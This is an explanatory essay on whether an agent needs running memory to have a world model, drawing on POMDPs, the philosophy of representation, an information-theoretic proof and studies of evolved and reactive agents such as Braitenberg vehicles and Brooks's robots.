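# Whether an agent needs memory to model its world

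## What does it mean to say that a model of the world needs memory?

A world model is information that a system has about its surroundings and can use to predict them or act in them. Engineers have long built such models into control systems, and artificial intelligence researchers now use the term so freely that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". A recurring claim is that world models require memory. On this view, a system that keeps nothing from past inputs can respond to the world but cannot represent it, because a model of the world arises from a compressed record of the past.

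A lamp with a light sensor switches on when it is dark, regardless of what happened earlier. A navigator bringing a ship home through fog cannot see the harbour, but she knows where it is because she took a bearing while the coast was still in sight and has since tracked the ship's speed and heading on a chart. She sees only grey, and would see the same grey if the harbour were on the other side of the ship, so her knowledge of where it is must come from something other than her present view.

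The lamp and the navigator both count as agents in the broad sense usual in the field. Section *2.1 Agents and Environments* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include a lamp, a worm and a corporation. Section *2.4 Acting with Reasoning* treats the navigator's method, dead reckoning, as one extreme. A controller with a good enough model of the world's state, and of how that state changes, can predict the next state and ignore its sensors. In practice, small errors, such as those from a slipping wheel, accumulate and soon make the estimate useless. The lamp is at the opposite extreme, since its action depends only on the current input.

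### The loop between agent and world

The same loop describes both cases. It runs in time steps. At step t the world is in some state wₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ, which depends on wₜ and usually reveals only part of it. The observation alters the agent's internal state, mₜ. The internal state determines the action, or the odds of each possible action, and the action together with wₜ determines the odds of the next world state. For the navigator,

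mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ),

so her new internal state depends on her old one as well as on what she has just seen. (It also depends on the orders she has just given; it does no harm to count those among her observations.) The lamp follows a shorter rule,

mₜ = f(oₜ),

from which the old state has dropped out.

A memoryless system is one that, like the lamp, has an internal state and output that depend at each moment only on its current input, its fixed structure and fresh chance. Fixed structure means the wiring, weights or rules that stay the same while the system acts, whether evolution, training or design set them. In the formulas it is the function f. Fresh chance is randomness drawn anew at each step, as if a die roll helped decide whether the lamp lit. It allows the same input to produce different outputs even though past inputs have no effect. The lamp lacks running memory, which is internal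 state that past inputs have changed and that affects how the system handles later ones. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, make much the same distinction between "reactive" agents, which act on the latest observation only, and "retentive" ones, which update a memory state with each observation.

Few physical devices are perfectly memoryless. The filament of an incandescent bulb stays hot for a moment after the current stops, and its temperature affects both its light and its resistance. A light-emitting diode is much closer to memoryless.

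Whether a system is memoryless also depends on where we draw the boundary between it and the world. Fox and Tishby show that for any retentive agent there is a reactive agent that behaves identically in a suitably modified world. Their construction splits each time step in two. In the first half, the agent computes its new memory state and, instead of keeping it, writes it to external storage, which counts as an action on the world. In the second half, it reads the stored state back as an observation and acts on it. So a navigator with total amnesia who writes every position in a logbook and reads the log before every order is memoryless if we count the log as part of the world, but has running memory if we count it as part of her.

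An agent's history is the full sequence of its inputs and actions so far, and its policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probabilities of its actions, from the information available to it. Theorists often write a policy as a function of the whole history. This notation doesn't imply that the agent stores its history, since a rule that uses only the latest input is also a function of the history. An agent can use only the part of its history that it has encoded. *2.1 Agents and Environments* gives the example of a program that stocks up on toilet paper when the price falls below 90 per cent of its average over the last 20 days. The program can't tell from today's price alone whether that price is low. It must either store the 20 prices or keep a single running estimate of the average and update it daily, which takes less memory.

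### Hidden state

The average price is a fact about the past. More often an agent needs a fact about the present that it cannot see, such as the position of the harbour. Hidden state means facts about the world that matter now but that the current input does not determine.

The usual formal setting for problems with hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world and the agent's possible actions and observations. It also gives the probability of each next state after each action, the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward that the agent tries to accumulate. "Markov" means that the present state and the action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so earlier states add no information. An agent may still need a history because it sees only part of the present state.

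*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the problem with a robot lost in an office building whose corridors look alike, then reduces the example to four squares in a row. The robot recognises the goal, the third square from the left, when it arrives, but the other three squares look identical. It can try to move east or west. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, unless a wall at the end of the row stops it.

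Suppose the agent is equally likely to start on any of the three blank squares. It tries to go east and finds itself on a blank square. It probably either moved one square from the left end or started at the right end and was stopped by the wall. A misstep that would leave it at the left end is much less likely. Given that it didn't see the goal, the probabilities are 10 per cent for the first square, 45 for the second and 45 for the fourth. If it tries to go east again and still sees a blank square, they become about 10, 16 and 74 per cent.

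Because the view has stayed the same throughout, a memoryless robot would end in the same internal state it started in, apart from chance. A robot that keeps track would start with no idea where it is and end with a fair guess.

That calculation uses two kinds of information, and either could be called a "world model". The first is a dynamics model, which describes how the world changes, including in response to actions. Here it consists of the layout of the squares and the figures 0.9 and 0.1. The second is a state estimate, which describes how the world is now, including the parts the agent does not currently sense. Here it consists of the figures 10, 16 and 74 per cent.

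### The argument in premises

With these terms, the case for memory is short.

1. A system has a model of the world only if it carries information about the world that its present input does not supply.
2. In a memoryless system the present input fixes the internal state, given the system's fixed structure and leaving fresh chance aside.
3. So a memoryless system has no model of the world.

The conclusion depends on an unstated step that can be proved with information theory: a state computed from an input cannot contain more information about the world than the input did.

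The reason to accept premise 1 is that without it almost anything would have a world model. A mirror, for example, carries a great deal of information about the room, all of it supplied by the light now striking it. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the premise part of a definition, under which the internal state of a learned world model must summarise aspects of the world beyond the current observation, change over time in ways that help predict what comes next, and reflect the consequences of the agent's actions. Kim uses these conditions to exclude systems that encode what is in a picture without modelling how the scene will change.

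Some version of this idea is often taught. Slides for an artificial intelligence course at Drake University recommend that an agent in a partly visible world keep internal states that depend on its past inputs and use them to build a model of the environment. That is advice about what works, whereas the argument above is about what is necessary. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical results on POMDPs have the same limit. They show that an agent can achieve optimal control using beliefs about the hidden state, but leave open whether it has to. The argument is also about having a model rather than doing well, since the lamp does its job perfectly without one.

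### Whether fixed structure counts

Premise 1 is about what a system carries and premise 2 is about its internal state, so the two combine only if everything a system carries is in its internal state. The navigator's case makes that doubtful. She knows where the harbour is partly because she has tracked the ship since the coast disappeared, which is running memory. But she also relies on knowing how far a ship travels in an hour at a given speed, which she did not learn on this voyage and which stays as fixed throughout it as the lamp's wiring.

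The discussion beneath *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), a blog post on memory as compressed history, contains a clearer example. The designers of a Mars rover know the planet's gravity in advance, and they build the software and even the hardware around it. They do not know the wind at the landing site, so the rover has to measure it and store the result before taking it into account. Some expectations about wind are also built in, such as how often it is likely to change and therefore how often to measure it. If someone erased the rover's running memory every second, it would lose its wind measurements but would still be designed for Martian gravity.

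If fixed structure counts as carrying information, the rover still carries information about Mars that its present input does not supply. The conclusion then no longer follows from the premises, because premise 2 puts no limit on what fixed structure may contain. If only internal state counts, the conclusion does follow, but premise 1 needs its own defence. Someone has to explain why a model must be in the part of a system that changes, when the fixed part can be just as accurate about the world and just as useful in action.

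One could reply that fixed structure is also memory, on a longer timescale. The engineers learned about Martian gravity from observation, and evolution and training shape a system through what happened in the past. This reply keeps a link between models and the past, but it implies that the lamp has a memory too, since somebody set its threshold knowing how dark it gets at dusk. The lamp can then no longer serve as the example of a thing without memory.

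### A model of the dynamics or of the present state

The other ambiguity is in the word "model". *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a model of a world as a representation of its state at a particular time "and/or the dynamics of the world", and it matters which is meant. The Drake slides switch between these senses within a few lines. The "model of the environment" that an agent builds from its past inputs seems to be a state estimate, while the "model of the world" mentioned next is information about how the world evolves.

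Researchers who do choose a definition don't all choose the same one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. They explicitly distinguish this from using the term for representations of the environment's state alone. By their definition, the lost robot's world model includes the 0.9 and 0.1 but not the 10, 16 and 74 per cent. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, by contrast, writes that world models are about state and representation, "not only about rules". Potapov's test environment is a maze whose walls the player cannot see, and in some versions stepping into a river carries the player downstream in an undisclosed direction. A player can know all the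 rules of such a maze and still not know where the exit is.

The argument for memory looks much stronger for state estimates than for dynamics. In the row of four squares, the robot's view is the same at the first moment and the last, so no robot could tell them apart from the view alone, however it was built. But the figures for the dynamics, 0.9 and 0.1, could have been built into the robot from the start.

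The two ambiguities often line up, with dynamics in fixed structure and state estimates in running memory, but there are exceptions in both directions. A navigator who learned the chart years ago holds the harbour's current position in fixed structure, because harbours do not move. An agent may also have to learn the dynamics as it goes and keep them in running memory. Zhu observes that history can stay useful to an agent that sees the complete physical state, because past transitions help to show how an unfamiliar environment works. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in this position. Each episode takes place under one of several sets of dynamics, and the agent has to work out which from its own trajectory. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which the environment is fixed or the agent receives a label for it, so that an observer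 can recover a model from the agent's policy without examining its memory. Similarly, a navigator who takes over an unfamiliar ship in clear weather can see the whole harbour but still has to learn from the first few turns of the wheel how the ship responds to the helm.

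## What is the difference between responding to the world and representing it?

The first premise of the argument for memory is that carrying information about the world differs from merely reacting to it. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line. Artiga (2026) describes liberal views on which a detector can be a genuine representation. A detector is a mechanism that is triggered by a specific stimulus and produces a particular effect downstream. On these views, the firing of a light-sensitive cell in the eye would count as a representation. Many philosophers find this too permissive and look for criteria that exclude mere detectors.

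A thermostat is a good device to try these criteria on. An old-fashioned one contains a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room cools. At a set temperature it touches a contact, current flows and the furnace lights. Suppose that the contact opens again at the same temperature. The thermostat is then memoryless, apart from the short time the strip takes to warm or cool. (Many real thermostats switch off a degree or so above the point where they switch on. That gives them a little running memory, since between the two points the position of the contact depends on which one the room passed last.)

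### Standing in for what is absent

*Representational Genera* (John Haugeland, 1991) argues that plants that turn their leaves to follow the sun need not represent it, because the sun itself can steer the leaves (a reader quotes the passage in a comment on the 2017 blog post *representing plants*). Representation becomes possible when the thing that matters is not always present. Something else can then stand in for it and guide behaviour. The stand-in is the representation, and the thing it stands in for is its content.

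By this test the thermostat represents nothing. Its strip responds only to air that is present, and the device has nothing that could stand in for the air and run the furnace if the air were absent. A young sunflower is a harder case because it follows the sun by day but turns back towards the east at night, when there is no sun to guide it. Haugeland's remark about direct guidance applies only to the daytime movement.

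In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used the same idea to challenge theorists who want to explain minds without representations. They called some problems "representation-hungry". According to Facchin's (2026) summary in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, the challenge is that nobody has yet given a representation-free account of thinking about absent or abstract things, so any general conclusion against representations is premature. Facchin grants that attempts to meet the challenge have not convinced the other side, and tries to defuse it instead.

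An agent needs running memory to represent something absent if that thing can vary without changing the present input. If the thing never changes, a stand-in for it can be part of the agent's fixed structure. Representing abstract properties doesn't obviously require memory. A vending machine sorts coins by value, a very abstract property, using only the coin in the slot.

### The possibility of error

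Fred Dretske approached representation through natural signs. Feser (2010) gives the examples of spots, which mean measles, and expanding metal, which means a rise in temperature. These signs cannot be wrong, because they mean whatever causes them. If a wiring fault sets off a doorbell, the ringing is a natural sign of the fault, not a false sign that someone pressed the button. But beliefs can be false, so a theory of representation has to allow for mistakes.

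According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, the most popular solution is to treat error as malfunction. On this view, a structure can be in error only if carrying information is its function, rather than something it merely happens to do. Dretske, one of the philosophers who take this approach, uses the thermostat as an example. An engineer builds the strip into the switch because its bend indicates the room's temperature, which gives the strip the function of indicating that temperature. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a freezing room, the strip straightens and the furnace stays off. The bend is still a natural sign of the strip's own temperature, but it misrepresents the room's.

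So the thermostat can misrepresent the temperature without any running memory. Objecting that its function comes from an engineer would not help the argument for memory, because evolution can give a function to an animal's reflex, which may be just as memoryless. Dretske's test does require a past, since something must have given the strip its function, but that past need only have shaped the fixed structure.

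### More than a trigger

William Ramsey thinks that cognitive scientists call many inner states "representations" that don't deserve the name. To meet what he calls the job description challenge, one must explain how a state functions in a system as a representation and not just as part of the machinery. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2009) argues that a state can't count as a representation just because some condition in the world reliably triggers it. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks it represents the shooter's finger. In a review of the book, Sprevak explains that Ramsey would redescribe most such states as causal relays or dispositions, and that he expects cognitive science to carry on much as before.

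The thermostat's strip fails this test because it only relays the temperature to the furnace, as a gun's firing pin relays the pull of the trigger to the cartridge. Adding running memory would not make it pass. A burglar alarm that keeps ringing after the door has closed has a state that outlasts its cause, but its latch is still a relay, like the firing pin. Running memory isn't clearly necessary for representation either. Ramsey accepts representations that work as a map does, by having a structure that matches the structure of what they represent, and that idea allows for a map that is built in.

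*Representation Re-construed* offers a way to defend the claim that receptors represent. It proposes that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they regard as organisms, which excludes gun parts but keeps the light-sensitive cells of the eye. This fits the way scientists talk, but it has the odd consequence that a cell and a thermostat could do the same thing and only the cell would count as representing. It also makes whether something represents depend partly on the observer.

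Ward (2026) applies Ramsey's challenge to states that direct behaviour, and concludes that such a state is a representation only if it can help bring about its outcome through different sorts of behaviour. A thermostat's dial setting fails this test because it can produce a warm room only by running the furnace. A controller that could also close the shutters might pass, even if it chose between the two using only its present readings.

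### Signals that describe and direct at once

Ruth Millikan gives a more permissive account in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), which begins with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. The list is directive when someone shops from it, so if the bag doesn't match the list, the contents of the bag are wrong, but when the list is used as an inventory it is descriptive, and a mismatch means the list is wrong. Millikan argues that some signals direct and describe at once, and she names them after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

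When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks come running. The call both directs the chicks, because its function is to bring them to her, and describes where food is, because coming to her feeds them only if there is food there. The chicks presumably run in direct response to the call, without first forming a belief about where the food is, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

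"Function" here means, very roughly, what things of a certain type did in the past that explains why more of them keep appearing. A hen's food call is an error when there is no food, because it cannot do what earlier calls did to keep hens calling. A thing can have a function without performing it reliably. An eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each speck of dirt it keeps out, and evolution may preserve it because of the few successes. Defining representation by function therefore has an advantage over the receptor notion, which ties representation to dependable triggering and so struggles to explain mistakes.

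*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes the arrangement in terms of a producer, which makes the sign, and a consumer, which uses it for some task of its own. In the thermostat, the producer would be the strip and the consumer would be the furnace. Manufacturers keep copying the design because it keeps rooms warm, and it does so by making the heating vary with the cold, much as the chicks' running varies with the position of the food. Millikan's own examples come from animals and people, but the thermostat seems to satisfy the conditions, which do not include running memory.

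Millikan treats the ability to store facts for which one has no immediate use as a later refinement. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, so both kinds of representation are useless without some capacity for inference. Signals that describe and direct at once don't need that capacity, so they could have come first. Running memory alone doesn't amount to the more advanced ability. Millikan cites evidence that a honeybee that follows another bee's dance marks the position of the nectar on an inner map. The mark outlasts the dance, so the bee has running memory. But if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, the mark still describes and directs at once, as the hen's call does.

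Other philosophers who explain representation by biological function have doubts about this. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the core of the theory, combined with Millikan's claim about simple signals, implies that every representation is both descriptive and directive. The pushmi-pullyu category would then no longer separate simple representations from sophisticated ones, which was much of the reason for introducing it. Papineau hesitates to speak of representation outside language and everyday psychology. He thinks the analysis of beliefs and desires depends on specific features that some simple biological systems lack.

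Millikan's view is still a serious problem for the claim that a memoryless system can respond to the world but cannot represent it. If the hen's call represents food, then representing and responding are sometimes the same event. One can avoid this problem by making a weaker claim that does not mention representation, namely that a memoryless system carries no information about the world beyond what its present input supplies. This claim is close to Haugeland's test and, unlike the philosophical versions, it can be proved.

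### A proof that memoryless states add nothing

Let W be the state of the world, O the observation and M the internal state. The entropy of a variable, written H, is the uncertainty about its value in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before it lands and 0 bits for anyone who has seen the result. H(M | O) is the average uncertainty about M that remains for someone who knows O, and H(M | O, W) is what remains for someone who knows W as well. The mutual information between W and M given O is the difference:

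I(W; M | O) = H(M | O) − H(M | O, W).

This quantity is symmetric, so it is also the number of bits that M reveals about W to someone who already knows O. In a memoryless system

M = f(O, N),

where f is the fixed structure and N is fresh chance, which is independent of W and O taken together. The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose that O has the value o. Then M = f(o, N), and only N can still vary. The probability that M has the value m is therefore the probability that f(o, N) = m.
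2. Suppose that W has the value w as well. M is still f(o, N), because W does not appear in the rule. N has the same probabilities as before, because it is independent of W and O together. So the probability that M has the value m is unchanged.
3. This holds for every w, o and m. Learning W therefore does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about M for someone who knows O, and H(M | O, W) = H(M | O).
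4. Subtracting one from the other gives I(W; M | O) = 0.

We can now prove the step that the argument for memory left unstated, which is that processing an input can't extract more information about the world than the input contained. The information that O and M jointly carry about W is I(W; O) + I(W; M | O), and the second term is zero. M alone can't carry more than O and M together, so I(W; M) ≤ I(W; O).

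The position of the thermostat's contact carries information about the weather outside, since cold days make rooms colder. But someone who already knows the temperature of the strip learns nothing more about the weather from the contact.

The proof does not apply to the navigator in fog because she has running memory. Suppose the harbour is equally likely to be to port or to starboard, and the fog gives no clue. If she always remembers the correct side, H(M | O) is 1 bit and H(M | O, W) is 0, so her memory adds 1 bit. If she remembers correctly nine times in ten, it adds about 0.53 bits.

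The proof holds only if O includes everything that reaches the system and N is independent of the world. With a second, unrecorded sensor, M would seem to contain information about the world that didn't come from O. And if the jitter in a circuit grew with humidity, the jitter would be a crude humidity sensor.

The proof's assumption that f is constant matters more for the wider question. Suppose a firm ships thermostats set to 17 degrees to Norway and thermostats set to 24 degrees to Egypt. Someone who finds a closed contact in a room at 20 degrees can infer that the room is in Egypt. The contact (M) carries information about the location (W) that the temperature (O) does not, without any running memory, because the fixed structure varies with the world. Holding f constant excludes this case. If the relevant fact is also constant, as with a single rover designed for Martian gravity, the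 mutual information is trivially zero because there is no uncertainty about gravity to remove. The result therefore applies to state estimates of things that vary while the structure stays the same, and it leaves open what the structure might contain.

### A measure of representation

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, turned the same quantity into a measure. They call it R and define it as the information that an agent's internal states share with its environment, given the states of its sensors. With E for the environment, M for the internal states (including the outputs) and S for the sensors, it is

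R = I(E; M | S) = I(E; M) − I(E; M; S),

where the last term is the information that all three have in common. The definition follows Haugeland's idea of standing in for what the senses no longer supply. The authors want to exclude devices like a digital camera, whose internal states match the scene in front of it point for point but are fully determined by its inputs.

The last term can be negative. Suppose an agent remembers whether it last saw an object on its left or its right, and now sees it on the other side. Neither the memory nor the present view alone shows which way the object is moving, but together they do. The internal state therefore carries no information about direction on its own but one bit when combined with the sensors, so R is 1 although I(E; M) is 0. In a follow-up study, *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*,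 Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) note that the shared term is mostly negative.

### Agents that sort falling blocks

Marstaller and colleagues evolved simulated agents on a simple task to see whether R tracks anything useful. The agent sits on the bottom row of a grid 20 units wide and 20 high, whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall from the top one at a time. Each block drops one unit per step and drifts one unit left or right, keeping the same direction throughout its fall. The agent can move one unit left or right, or stay put. It has to catch blocks two units wide and avoid blocks four units wide. A block counts as caught if any part of it lands on the agent. The 20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions give 80 different trials.

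The agent has four sensors that point straight up, two on each side of a blind spot two units wide. The sensors can produce eight patterns of readings, and only three identify the block's size. A small block over the blind spot triggers none of the sensors, so the readings are the same as when there is no block. No single reading shows which way a block is drifting, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments.

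Marstaller and colleagues write that agents can solve the task only with memory, but they do not show the data. At least for perfect scores, the geometry bears them out. Take an agent whose move depends only on its current reading. When its sensors are dark it must stand still. If it always moved right, it would keep pace with any small block drifting right out of view and never catch it. Now take two large blocks drifting right, the first starting just beyond the agent's right edge and the second starting with one unit over its left edge. The first takes 11 steps to come round to where the second began. From there it must repeat the second block's course, because the agent treats both alike. To land clear of the agent, it needs that course to pass overhead within nine steps. But a block that passes so quickly has time, in the second case, to come round again and land on the agent. (It could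 get clear a second time only if the agent moved left at every reading a large block can cause, and then a large block drifting left would stay above the agent from first contact.)

Memoryless agents can do fairly well. One such agent steps right when only its second sensor is lit, steps left when only its third is lit, and otherwise stands still. It catches all 40 small blocks and avoids 22 of the 40 large ones, for a score of 62 out of 80. A score that high is therefore not in itself evidence of memory.

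The study compared two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten hidden nodes. In the artificial neural networks, units add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a smooth squashing function. In the other kind, called Markov brains, every node is on or off and logic gates connect the nodes. A node in a Markov brain returns to "off" unless a gate switches it on again, so the network can keep information only by feeding it through a loop. The wiring of both kinds could evolve. Each kind had 200 runs, and each run began with a population of 100 random networks that evolved for 10,000 generations through mutation and selection for correct decisions.

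Average fitness, the share of the 80 trials that an agent gets right, rose in both Markov brains and neural networks, and so did average R. Markov brains did better on both measures. Eighteen of their 200 runs ended with perfect scores, whereas the best neural network got 77 trials right. The paper shows R only in graphs, in which the averages stay below 0.8 bits. The authors described the world with four yes-or-no facts, which were the block's size, its side, its direction and whether any sensor was active. R could have been at most 3 bits, because an agent's sensors always show whether any of them is active.

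Internal states carried more information about the world one step earlier than about the present. The amount peaked at two steps earlier and fell at three. The authors attribute this peak to the two or more steps it takes to tell which way a block is moving. But some of R could come from delay alone. Each node takes its new value from the values of the step before, so even a chain of gates with no loops holds a slightly old reading, which is a very short form of memory. That reading counts towards R whenever the current one has changed.

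Marstaller and colleagues say that the capacity to represent evolves, while the representations themselves form as the agent watches a block fall. Evolution could not have supplied the information that R measures, because no gene could specify which way the next block would drift. In the terms used here, evolution produced fixed structure that makes good use of running memory. That structure presumably also reflects regularities of the task, such as blocks never changing direction, but R cannot measure these because they hold in every trial.

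### Carrying information and using it

A high R shows that a system's internal states contain information about the world that its sensors lack, but not that the system uses that information. The authors give the example of a camera in a drawer with a photograph of the room on its memory card. The sensor registers only darkness, while the card holds the position of every chair. The formula therefore gives a large R, but the camera is no more of an agent than it was before.

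Marstaller and colleagues first argue that R reflects function because it rises with fitness. Among the Markov brains, the final values of R and fitness had a rank correlation of 0.55, which is very unlikely to be chance. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that the neural networks' units are poor at the logic needed to form memories. That may be right, but the correlation still supports their argument only for the Markov brains. They also mention that in earlier neural networks with fixed wiring, R stayed roughly constant while fitness rose, so those networks got better at the task without carrying more information.

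Their second answer concerns what drives the motors. They measured how much uncertainty about an agent's next move remained given its current sensor readings. In the Markov brains this uncertainty grew over the generations while the overall variety of moves stayed fairly constant, so the moves came to depend less on the latest input and more on internal states. The effect was weaker in the neural networks. This is better evidence because it concerns behaviour directly. But an internal clock, which carries no information about the block, could also drive the motors, so the result doesn't show that the internal states represent the block.

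The authors also measured R node by node, and found that some nodes mostly carried one feature of the block, such as its size, while others carried several. To find nodes that do nothing, they describe forcing a node on or off and checking whether fitness changes. Together, these methods could show that a node that carries a block's direction also matters for success. They would not quite show that it matters because it carries the direction, since forcing a node to a constant value also disrupts everything else it does.

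Hintze and colleagues in effect concede that a network can carry information about its environment without using it. They ran a similar task with Markov brains, ordinary recurrent neural networks (which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs) and long short-term memory networks (recurrent networks with a separate channel for keeping information). Of 400 runs for each kind, 154, 130 and 64 respectively reached perfect scores, so both kinds of neural network can master the task. They suggest that the ordinary recurrent networks probably hold some information about the environment from the start, because of how they are built, and have to evolve ways to use it. If that is right, a random recurrent network may already have a positive R while playing no better than chance.

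A more direct test would change only the content of the memory. An experimenter could reverse the direction an agent has stored for a falling block halfway through its fall, leave the sensors alone, and see whether the agent moved to where a block going the other way would land.

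## How much can a system do by reacting only to what it senses now?

A memoryless system has no information about the world beyond its present input, but that input may be all it needs. Many researchers turned to such reactive systems partly because of problems with early planning programs, which searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal and then carried it out. According to *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, these programs had great difficulty coping with changing surroundings in real time, and theorists proved that the method was intractable without major changes, meaning that the work required grew too fast for any practical computer.

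Even a model that uses few resources goes out of date when something moves, and it accumulates errors, as dead reckoning does. A fresh sensor reading avoids both problems. When that reading is enough to determine the right action, a model only uses more resources and adds another source of error.

### Two sensors and two motors

A system that reacts only to what it senses now can work with very little machinery, as the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg showed in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about small wheeled machines. One machine has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, and the motor turns faster when the sensor receives more light.

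Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor receives more light. If that sensor drives the left wheel, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, then slows as the light fades. If the wires cross, the left sensor drives the right wheel, and the vehicle swings towards the lamp, speeds up and hits it. Braitenberg called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive. He then made light slow the motors instead of speeding them up. With straight wires, the vehicle now turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it, which he called love. With crossed wires, it turns away and eventually drives off.

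These vehicles have no memory, or almost none. Their motor speed depends only on the light falling on the sensors at that moment. A heavy vehicle would coast a little after its motors slowed, and any vehicle's position depends on where it has been, but the wiring doesn't record either fact.

Such simple machines get stuck easily. A robot that turns away from obstacles may drive into a corner, where each wall turns it towards the other. *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*, a set of notes for a robotics course, suggests adding a little randomness to the robot's behaviour, or a monitor that breaks off any manoeuvre that has gone on too long. Randomness requires no memory, but the monitor has to measure how long a manoeuvre has lasted, which requires an internal state that carries over from one moment to the next.

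### Robots without a central map

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built real machines in a similar spirit in the 1980s. His robot Allen had three layers of control. The lowest steered it away from anything its sonar detected nearby. The second made it wander, choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so. The third made it look for distant places and head towards them. A higher layer could override the one below, but the lower layers kept running, so Allen still dodged people on its way across a room.

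Brooks summed up his approach in the phrase "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it often enough, and in the right way, doesn't need a copy. Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, used this approach to collect empty drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach out when its wheels stopped turning. Its fingers closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between them, and the arm drew back once they had closed on something. No part of the program sent another a message that the robot had found a can, so the arm also drew back if a person put a can between the fingers.

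Neither robot was strictly memoryless. Brooks built his layers from simple machines that switch between a few internal states, and gave them timers and registers for holding numbers. Allen's wandering layer had to store its heading until the next change, and the robot's third layer measured progress by counting wheel turns, which is dead reckoning again. Brooks mainly objected to a central model, a single description of the world that every part of a robot uses. His method allowed small stores of information scattered among the layers, and his student Maja Matarić later used it to build a robot that learned a map.

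Brooks's idea that a robot can use the world as its own model also has a limit, because the robot can consult the world only where its sensors reach. A harbour hidden by fog is still there, for example, but a navigator cannot find it by looking.

### The steam-engine governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed when its load changes. A computer could measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and start again. James Watt's much older governor does the job without these steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage closes the valve a little, which slows the engine down.

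Van Gelder argued that it is a mistake to describe the angle of the arms as representing the engine's speed. The angle and the speed continuously influence each other, and the mathematics describing this doesn't use the idea of one standing for the other. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. On Millikan's account of representation, Bechtel's view looks stronger.

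Whoever is right, the governor is not memoryless. Let θ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω the engine's speed, n the gear ratio between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a constant for friction. Then

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle is changing and θ″ is the rate at which θ′ is changing. The engine's present speed fixes only how the arms accelerate, given where they are and how they are moving. Their position therefore depends on past speeds as well. If the engine has just slowed down, the arms will still be higher than its present speed would keep them.

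This running memory mostly hinders the governor. Because the arms lag, they can go on closing the valve after the engine has slowed enough, and the speed then swings up and down, a fault engineers call hunting. At a steady speed, θ′ and θ″ are both zero. If the arms are raised, the equation then reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so the angle depends only on the present speed. A governor whose arms settled instantly would always obey this rule, so it would have no memory and would not hunt for this reason. Watt's device is good evidence that control can work without a map or a plan, but its memory contributes little to its success.

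### Moving to settle an ambiguous reading

When two situations look the same but call for different actions, moving can help a memoryless agent choose correctly, since its actions partly determine what it senses next. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, lists several ways to exploit this. The simplest is to seek out positions where the sensor readings are unambiguous.

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to resolve ambiguity in what it senses. Nolfi's *Evolving Emergent Behaviours* describes a small wheeled robot that had to find a cylinder in a walled arena and stay close to it. Its infrared sensors were connected directly to its two motors, and simulated evolution set the strengths of the connections. Walls and cylinders gave heavily overlapping readings, but the evolved robots succeeded without telling them apart. They drove forward when nothing was near, turned away from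 obstacles on either side and reversed from obstacles straight ahead. These reactions took the robot away from walls, but near the cylinder each reaction changed the readings in a way that triggered the opposite one, so the robot rocked back and forth on the spot. The rules worked only if the movements were the right size, which suggests that evolution had fitted the robot's fixed structure to the shapes in its arena.

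Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, compared reactive agents, which have no internal memory, with agents that do, on a task much like the falling-block task of Marstaller and colleagues. Both kinds coped with ambiguous sensor readings, the reactive agents by using the environment as an external memory and the others by using their internal memory. Van Dartel (2005), in *Situated representation*, adds that reactive robots coped better when their response to several sensors at once could differ from the sum of their responses to each.

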